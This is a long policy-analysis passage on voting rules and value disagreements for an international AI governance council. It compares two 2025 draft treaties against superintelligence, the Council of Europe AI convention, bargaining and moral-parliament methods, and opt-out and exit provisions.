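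The WTO made a similar change to how it settles disputes. Under GATT, the losing government could block the adoption of a ruling against it. Since 1995, the WTO has adopted rulings automatically unless every member, including the winner, objects. But appointing appeal judges still required consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear appeals. A losing government can now prevent a ruling from being adopted by appealing it, because there are no judges to hear the appeal. Founders of an AI council should therefore check the voting thresholds for appointments and budgets as carefully as the one for inspections, since a member that can block any of these decisions can stop the council from working.

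### Two draft treaties against superintelligence

Two draft agreements from the autumn of 2025 take opposite approaches to voting. Both would stop states from developing artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September as a companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two months later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American nonprofit where both men work, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which kept much of the text but replaced the council.

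| | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 5 permanent members of the UN Security Council and 10 elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Most decisions | Majority | Every council member must agree |
| Exemptions, for example for medical AI | Two thirds of the council | Technical body, unless a council member vetoes them |
| Amendments | Every party to the treaty | Every council member |

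Under the September draft, the five permanent members would have seats but no vetoes. The draft's notes cite the chemical weapons organisation and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose councils can also outvote a member. On technical changes, such as lowering the limit on training, members would have 24 hours to seek consensus. A majority of those present and voting would then decide.

The quorum is two thirds, or 10 members. If exactly 10 attended and voted, six could confirm a technical change. The 10 elected members could form a quorum by themselves and tighten limits on American and Chinese companies with neither government present. This allows the council to act against a reluctant great power, but it also gives that power a strong reason not to join. Outvoted members could try to block decisions by staying away. If the five permanent members and one ally did so, only nine members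 would be left, one short of a quorum.

Majority rule is also risky for weaker states. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common where members decided by majority or weighted vote than where they decided unanimously. They interpret the right to leave as insurance for weak states against harmful later decisions. The September draft lets a party leave after 12 months' notice, but the party must first give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Other states could still use force against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These conditions make sense if one defector could endanger everyone, but they remove most of the protection that a right to leave would give weak states.

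In their November draft, Scher and colleagues give the first two council seats to the United States and China because no agreement could work without both countries. They want a small council so that it can change the rules quickly, and they leave later membership to negotiation. Other governments could join its discussions by invitation, but without a vote. A technical body would run the system from day to day, and either council member could veto its decisions.

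If two governments each held a veto and each independently agreed to 90 percent of proposals, the council would accept 81 percent. With three vetoes it would accept 73 percent, and with five, 59 percent. Adding members with vetoes would make the council more representative but reduce the share of proposals it accepts.

The vetoes also cover enforcement. The council approves short-notice inspections and needs consensus to act, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own data centre. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries verify compliance independently, including through their intelligence agencies. That may reveal a violation, but evidence from a rival's spies is easier to dismiss than a report from neutral inspectors.

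A veto would often favour caution, because deadlock would leave the original ban in place. But a fixed limit weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit would have to fall by a factor of 27 in three years to keep the same models out of reach. The draft restricts research partly to slow this improvement. If the restrictions failed, a government could loosen the treaty in practice by blocking updates to it.

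The two drafts also differ on what happens when no one responds to a request for a medium-sized training run, one below the ban but large enough to need monitoring. In the September version, the run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend its review. An overworked agency might therefore let a dangerous run through by missing the deadline. In the November version, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each run in writing, so either government could delay a harmless medical project in a third country, perhaps to get something else it wanted.

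### Emergency powers

Even a council that decides by simple majority may take too long to assemble. If waiting would create a security risk, both drafts let the director-general, who heads the permanent staff, immediately change the limit on training, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. To last longer than 30 days, a change needs a majority of the council in the September draft, and the agreement of both the United States and China in the November draft.

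The World Health Organization already gives one official a similar responsibility. Its director-general consults a committee of experts before declaring an international health emergency, but makes the final decision. In July 2022 the committee considering mpox split nine to six against a declaration, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency anyway. His recommendations to governments were not binding and would expire after three months unless he renewed them. An order to stop a training run would cost its developer far more, so governments would probably watch the choice of director-general much more closely.

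In the September draft, the council can remove the director-general by a two-thirds vote. The November draft requires consensus, so one government could keep a director-general whom the other no longer trusted. The government that had lost trust could veto the technical body's decisions, but the draft does not make clear whether it could cancel an emergency change during the first 30 days. If it could, the emergency power would be useless against the two countries most likely to need restraining.

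Thirty days may also be too short. A developer facing a temporary limit could pause a three-month run, wait for the council to deadlock and then continue. Neither draft's article on emergency changes settles whether the director-general could issue the same order again. A charter could instead keep emergency limits in force until the council voted to lift them. Under majority rule, that would give members time to examine the evidence. In a two-member council with vetoes, however, either government could make a limit permanent by vetoing its removal, so the founders would need to add a final expiry date.

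## Deciding when members disagree about values

Any voting rule can leave some members on the losing side, and a government that thinks a decision is morally wrong may refuse to carry it out. Some methods help a council avoid such votes, and others limit what the losers have to accept. Members need to know what kind of disagreement they have before they choose a method.

### Facts, interests and values

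Better evidence can settle a dispute over facts. Members might disagree about whether a new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and careful tests would bring them closer to agreement. In a dispute over interests, such as who may buy advanced chips, both sides can accept the same facts and still want the same scarce thing, so more evidence won't help but a good enough offer might.

Evidence and concessions are both unlikely to settle a dispute over values. Suppose one member thinks governments may use AI to track people in public places or remove online criticism of their leaders, and another thinks no government may do either. A study showing that the software rarely makes mistakes would not bring them closer to agreement.

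Most real disputes mix facts, values and interests. All the members might agree that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, but whether that chance is too high is a question of values. A member whose company owns the model also has an interest in the answer.

Factual disputes can also last longer than a council can wait. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss its risks for eight weeks. At the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent in the worried group and 0.12 percent among the sceptics.

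Members may present an interest as a principle because it sounds better. Offering a trade can help tell the two apart. If a government says it objects to inspections on principle but accepts them in return for chips, it was probably using the objection to get chips.

### The same rule for different reasons

In an overlapping consensus, parties support the same rules for different moral reasons, each drawing on its own tradition. Rawls developed the idea in *Political Liberalism* (1993). The rules must not depend on any one religion or philosophy. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which each side keeps only while it is too weak to impose its own rules. A group in an overlapping consensus would keep the rules even if it became dominant.

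The usual example of agreement without shared reasons is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled how people with violently opposed beliefs explained their agreement on a list of rights: "we agree about the rights but on condition that no one asks us why." The drafters did much the same with Article 1. Brazil wanted it to state that God had created human beings in his image, and an earlier draft had attributed reason and conscience to "nature". Peng Chun Chang, the Chinese delegate, argued for leaving out both references, and the final text gives no source for reason and conscience.

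The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Saudi Arabia objected to the right to change one's religion, and the Soviet bloc objected for other reasons. The declaration was not binding. States took another 18 years to agree on binding treaties, and they needed two, one for civil and political rights and one for economic, social and cultural rights.

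In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This may be an example of governments supporting the same rule on AI for different reasons. One might believe that only a person can bear moral responsibility for so many deaths, and another that only the national leader has the authority. Under Rawls's test, the agreement is a truce if either government would abandon the rule once its own AI became much more reliable than its rival's.

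Rawls was writing about citizens of a constitutional democracy, who already share courts, elections and some habits of compromise. Members of a worldwide AI council would share much less. Rawls also expected agreement only among people with "reasonable" views, meaning people willing to offer others fair terms. That condition leaves out some of the governments a council would most need.

### Agreement on cases

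Judges often have to decide a case without agreeing on a theory of justice. According to Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, they do this by agreeing on the result and a narrow reason for it. When an abstract question divides them, they move to a more specific one. The resulting agreement is incompletely theorized because they agree on the decision but not on the principle behind it.

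People who disagree about values can still agree on a rule, as a British committee on embryo research did. The committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, included people who disagreed deeply about an embryo's moral status. In 1984 most of them agreed that scientists could study embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament made this limit law in 1990, and other countries adopted it. Members of an AI council could similarly agree on a cap on computation, even if one feared losing control of AI and another mainly wanted to protect jobs.

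The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory was easy to keep for decades because nobody could grow one that long. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days, and some scientists began asking for a longer limit. Those who had agreed on 14 days had no shared principle for choosing a new number. A cap on the computation used to train AI would face the same problem much sooner, because training methods improve every year.

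*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes that researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry more about advanced systems agree on policies they support for different reasons. The paper recommends this method when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. For example, both groups might support limits on publishing risky research, one to prevent fraud and the other to prevent a later catastrophe.

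Stix and Maas warn that such agreements may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out their limits. A quick deal can also end a debate that would have led to a better policy. Stix and Maas sketch the method but do not test it, and the two groups of researchers they discuss have much more in common than the governments of the United States and China.

They also warn about vagueness. Members who cannot agree on a particular safety test may agree on "responsible AI" instead, and then have neither a usable rule nor an open debate. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) accepts that agreements on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" are crucial for writing constitutions. But courts usually decide what those phrases mean. Without a court, abstract wording can hide large disagreements about particular cases, as a passage in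 the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) points out.

### Shared words with different meanings

In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from governments, companies and other groups, and found no principle that appeared in all of them. Transparency appeared in 73, fairness or justice in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The guidelines also differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to follow them. Most of the guidelines came from rich countries, so the review probably underestimated the disagreement worldwide.

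Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues expanded the search to 200 documents in 2023 and again found a common vocabulary, which they sorted into 17 principles. Counting words this way cannot show whether two governments would make the same decision.

Recent agreements suggest that governments can accept the same text without agreeing on what it means. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires "adequate" transparency, suited to the context and the risk, and leaves each state to decide what is adequate. The US–China agreement on military AI in November 2026 is even less clear, since the American Treasury Secretary described it in two different ways in one interview. A council can check for hidden disagreement before adopting a text by asking members to apply it to a few invented cases, such as whether police may scan a crowd at a protest. If members give opposite answers, they agree on the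 wording but not on what it allows.

### A mandate limited to shared dangers

A council can avoid many disputes over values by not covering the subjects that cause them. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* would limit the organisation to preventing catastrophes from advanced AI, leaving out privacy, bias and market rules because governments are far from a worldwide agreement on them. The organisation's short charter would cover transparency, non-malicious use and minimum safety standards. Regions that wanted stricter standards could add their own agreements.

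Governments would keep a veto over the basic standards but not their technical enforcement. The organisation would license the online interfaces through which customers use the most powerful models, and could withdraw a licence from anyone who broke the rules. Bayer acknowledges that developers could evade this by using unregistered interfaces or running models privately.

The UN negotiations on human cloning support a narrow mandate. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty to ban cloning to produce babies, a practice almost every government opposed. The United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for research, which Britain and several other countries allowed. The push for a wider ban prevented a treaty. In 2005 the UN General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration against all human cloning "incompatible with human dignity", by 84 votes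 to 34 with 37 abstentions.

But a mandate to prevent catastrophes still requires judgements about values. If a government used AI to make itself impossible to remove, some people would consider that a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic, while the government would call it stability. "Non-malicious use" raises the same problem, because members may disagree about whether a system that identifies protesters is malicious or ordinary policing. Bayer's charter would work best if it listed specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control, and left disputed ones for later.

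A narrow mandate may also offer too little to countries that mainly want access to AI. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that in November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The nuclear treaty of 1968 covered more than danger. In return for promising not to acquire nuclear weapons, states without them received a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of talks on disarmament.

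### Trading across issues

Bargaining lets each member give way on what it cares about less. John Nash's 1950 article *The Bargaining Problem* gives a rule for choosing among the possible deals:

best deal = the one with the largest value of (A's gain × B's gain)

Nash's bargaining rule chooses the deal that gives the largest product of the two sides' gains. Each gain is the difference between what a side gets from the deal and what it would get without one. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. No other deal is better for both sides than the chosen one. Sides in identical positions gain equally. Changing the units used to measure one side's gains does not change which deal is chosen, and neither does removing a deal that the rule would not have chosen.

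Suppose A wants to inspect B's data centres, and B wants chips that A controls. A would gain 10 points from inspections, and B would lose 2. If A supplied all the chips B wants, B would gain 10 points and A would lose 10. Neither would agree to the other's request for nothing, but both could gain by trading inspections for some of the chips.

| Share of the chips B gets in return for inspections | A's gain | B's gain | Product |
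|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 80% | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 100% | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Nash's rule gives B 60 percent of the chips. But if B could get chips worth 2 points from smugglers without a deal, the rule would give it 70 percent, leaving A with 3 points and B with 5. The rule gives a side more when it would do better without a deal, so it is a better guide to what two powers might accept than to what is fair.

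Trading works less well for values that people regard as sacred. In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees about imaginary peace deals that required giving up land or the right to return to it. Among people who considered the land or the right sacred, adding money to the deal increased anger and support for violence. Support for violence fell when the other side made a painful symbolic concession. An AI council that offered chips in exchange for looser rules on censorship might offend the governments it wanted to persuade.

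### Voting and recording dissent

If members cannot agree or trade, they can vote. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, simple majority is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets any one voter break a tie. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that a majority vote respects people who disagree because it counts their views equally and does not require the losers to pretend they have changed their minds.

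A council can strengthen respect for its decisions by publishing the votes and letting the losing members explain their reasons. Britain voted against the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning and announced that research there would continue. This was awkward for the majority but more honest than a consensus text that each side interpreted differently. A recorded vote also gives a government a clear position that it can later change. The Soviet Union abstained on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but in the Helsinki agreement of 1975 it promised to act in line with the declaration.

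Waldron's argument is weakest when the same members always lose. A government that loses a vote on chip prices this year may win one on inspections next year. But if members split two to one over whether every AI rule should rest on human rights, the smaller group could lose every vote on the subject for decades, and recording its objections would not give it any influence.

### Leaving the matter to each state

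The European Court of Human Rights often avoids imposing one answer where moral views differ. In 1976 it considered Britain's seizure of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a guide for children with a frank chapter on sex. The book was on sale in several other European countries, but the judges found no common European idea of morals and ruled that national authorities were usually better placed than the court to decide. An AI council could likewise let each country decide how chatbots discuss sex or religion.

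Leaving disputed questions to each state does little for people who disagree with their own government. A council that let each state decide its own policy on surveillance would avoid a quarrel among governments, but the people under surveillance would suffer for it.

The Council of Europe's AI convention left several of its hardest questions to each state. The Council's 46 member states, the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States and the Vatican, worked on the convention for two years, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. China, India and Russia did not take part. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study based partly on interviews with people involved, Hoxtell (2025) found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, although the United States had no vote.

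Campaigners could speak in the plenary but could not join the group that drafted the text. The Center for AI and Digital Policy and three other organisations protested against this exclusion in January 2023. Officials told Hoxtell that governments would work faster and speak more openly alone, because governments' positions had been leaking. Far fewer company representatives attended after a draft in July 2023 made clear that the convention would create few problems for them.

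The two dominant negotiators wanted opposite exemptions.

| | European Commission | United States | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Include them unless a state opts out | Include them only if a state opts in | Each state must address the risks but chooses how |
| National security | Leave it out | Include it | States need not apply the convention |

According to Hoxtell, American officials could not accept rules for companies because Congress had not passed any. They wanted to cover national security so that governments that abuse human rights would have to accept limits on their security services in order to join. The Commission wanted to cover companies, which the EU's AI Act already regulated, but it had no mandate from the EU's member states to negotiate on national security. Governments that professed the same values therefore disagreed mostly because of their domestic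 laws, and the text included exemptions for both companies and national security.

Under Article 3, a state can apply the convention's main obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice at any time. Norway chose the main obligations and Ukraine chose other measures. Hoxtell calls the result a victory for the American position. Even so, states that choose other measures still have a duty, however vague, to address the risks from companies.

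The security exemption comes with an "understanding" that states will respect international law and their own democratic institutions. But states must report only on how they deal with public authorities and companies under Article 3, so they don't have to report how they use the exemption. The convention doesn't cover national defence. Each state also decides for itself whether any use of AI is bad enough to consider banning, so the convention doesn't settle the dispute over surveillance.

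In *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly (PACE) called the convention's treatment of companies a "significant loophole". It asked for a security exemption that states could use only when "necessary", but governments kept their wording. ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024), signed by many campaign groups, had already asked for equal treatment of the public and private sectors. After the convention was adopted, ECNL's *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024) also criticised its vague wording and its lack of a general principle on health and the environment. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warned that unclear duties for companies make the law less predictable.

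Defenders of the convention can answer that a stricter text would have had fewer members. Germany, France and several other EU states preferred wide participation to an ambitious text. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister particularly welcomed the freedom to adapt measures to each country's legal system, according to the news site Meta.mk.

So far the flexibility has brought signatures but few ratifications. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved the Council of Europe's convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, and by late October was still the only one of the 21 signatories to have done so. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe member states, and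 the EU is not a member state. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The negotiators may therefore have weakened the rules on companies for the United States without getting it to join.

### Choosing the values of a shared AI

Letting each state decide for itself becomes harder if members own an AI system together. Under MacAskill's plan for a joint project, a supermajority would choose the system's values. Some choices could still vary by country, since one model can follow different instructions about alcohol or religious satire in different places. But members need a common answer on whether the system obeys an order to shut down and whether it may help one member spy on another.

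The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that people who disagree about morality should look for fair principles for AI rather than wait to discover the true ones. Voting and bargaining are two ways to do this. A third is the moral parliament, which Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for a person unsure which ethical theory is right. Each theory gets seats in proportion to the probability that it is correct, and the delegates bargain before they vote.

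The option with the most votes wins, so the delegates for a theory with 60 percent of the seats could ignore the rest. To prevent this, Bostrom suggested that delegates behave as if a lottery would decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. A delegate for the larger theory would then expect a 40 percent chance of losing and would have a reason to compromise.

An invented example shows how much the rules matter. Suppose a council must settle ten questions about an AI's values. Members with 60 percent of the seats hold one view, and the other 40 percent hold the opposite view. Three questions matter greatly to the majority, three others to the minority, and the last four matter a little to both. Each side gets 5 points for winning a question that matters greatly to it and 1 point for winning any other. The bargains in the table follow Nash's rule.

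| How the council decides | Majority's points | Minority's points |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each question | 22 | 0 |
| Lottery on each question | 13.2 on average | 8.8 on average |
| Bargain, with a majority vote if it fails | 22 | 0 |
| Bargain, with a lottery if it fails | 19 | 15 |
| Bargain, with no AI system if it fails | 17 | 17 |

If a failed bargain would lead to a lottery, the two sides agree that each wins the three questions it cares about most and the majority wins the other four. Both do better than they would in the lottery. But if a failed bargain would lead to a majority vote, the majority has no reason to offer anything. The rule for what happens without a deal therefore matters more to a permanent minority than its right to negotiate.

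Bargaining protects a minority well if the minority can stop the project, for example by withholding chips, but it does little for a small country that the others can do without. A moral parliament would protect that country better because the rules, rather than the country's power, determine what it gets if no agreement is reached. A group with 2 percent of the seats could still win a question that mattered greatly to it and little to anyone else. A two-thirds rule would protect the 40 percent in the example, but not a minority of 30 percent.

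No international body has tried a moral parliament, and someone would have to decide which ethical views get seats. Bostrom would allocate seats by the probability that each theory is right, but governments are unlikely to agree on those probabilities. Allocating them by the number of people who hold each view would be easier to defend politically, although a view's popularity does not make it true. Governments would probably also want to choose who speaks for their citizens' beliefs. Delegates could exaggerate how much they care about a question. If both sides care most about the same question, they have little to trade.

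Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried a simpler way to protect minorities in 2023. They asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on them. The participants fell into two groups with different opinions. To favour rules that both groups supported, the organisers scored each rule by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A rule with 95 percent support in one group and 35 percent in the other would score 0.33, while one with 60 percent in both would score 0.36, although its average support is lower. As in Nash's rule, high support in one group cannot easily make up for low support in the other. But the method tends to drop rules that divide people, and a council would sometimes have to decide on those too.

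The council can reduce the harm to a minority by making its choice temporary, whatever rule it uses. Stix and Maas mention the fear that one generation might use AI to lock in its values indefinitely. A charter could require a new decision on the system's values every few years and forbid members to use the system to prevent that decision. It could also rule out a few uses from the start, such as identifying people for persecution because of their religion. Members would find it easier to agree on such a list before they knew which of them would be in the minority.

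### What an outvoted member can do

Governments that lose a vote can comply, opt out, reserve their position or leave. Members of the International Whaling Commission have done all of these. In 1982 the commission voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to suspend commercial whaling. Norway used its right to object and was not bound. Japan also objected but withdrew its objection under American pressure and stopped commercial whaling. It continued to kill whales under an exemption for research, and left the commission in 2019. Iceland left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation stating that it did not accept the ban.

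Members are less likely to comply when a vote concerns national identity. In September 2015, EU governments voted to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. Hungary, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Romania voted against. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision in court and lost, but Hungary took nobody under the scheme. The EU could not enforce this vote even with its courts and shared budget, and an AI council would find it harder to enforce a similar one.

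An opt-out lets a member stay in an agreement without being bound by one part of it. Danish voters narrowly rejected the EU's Maastricht Treaty in 1992, and it could not take effect without Denmark. The other governments offered Denmark opt-outs on the common currency, defence, justice and citizenship, and Danes accepted the treaty the next year. The treaty survived because Denmark's staying out of the common currency did little harm to the countries that joined it. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Danes voted to give up the defence opt-out.

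A government can put its disagreement on the record without changing its legal duties, or it can make a formal reservation that limits them. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on treaties, a reservation must not defeat a treaty's purpose, but states often disagree about which reservations do so. Saudi Arabia joined the UN convention on women's rights in 2000 with a reservation against any term that conflicts with Islamic law. Several European governments objected, but Saudi Arabia remained a party. The Council of Europe's AI convention avoids this problem by allowing only one reservation, for federal states whose central government lacks some of the necessary powers. This strict rule was workable because the main text already gives governments so much freedom.

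A government can leave the Council of Europe's AI convention with a little more than three months' notice, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. North Korea built up its nuclear programme while it was a member of that treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. A member of an AI council could similarly use shared research or chips to catch up and then leave.

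An opt-out is reasonable when most of its effects stay inside the country that uses it. If one of 38 members opted out of a rule on how chatbots discuss religion, people in the other 37 would keep nearly all the benefit. The same is true of a duty to warn people that they are talking to a machine. Letting a few governments refuse such rules could bring many more into the agreement.

A limit on dangerous training works differently, because a single training run could harm everyone. If one of the 38 countries opted out and had enough chips, developers could move there, and the restraint of the other 37 might achieve nothing. Those 37 would also have less reason to keep their promises. A country without large data centres would do less damage by opting out, unless someone later built one there.

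Members that object to the limit could still ask the council to exempt a particular training run, such as one for medical research, as long as inspectors could check the run and the council could withdraw permission. The limit would also need stricter exit terms than three months' notice, because a member could finish a training run in that time. The terms could require a departing member to give up its largest clusters of chips before it leaves, as in the September 2025 draft treaty against superintelligence.
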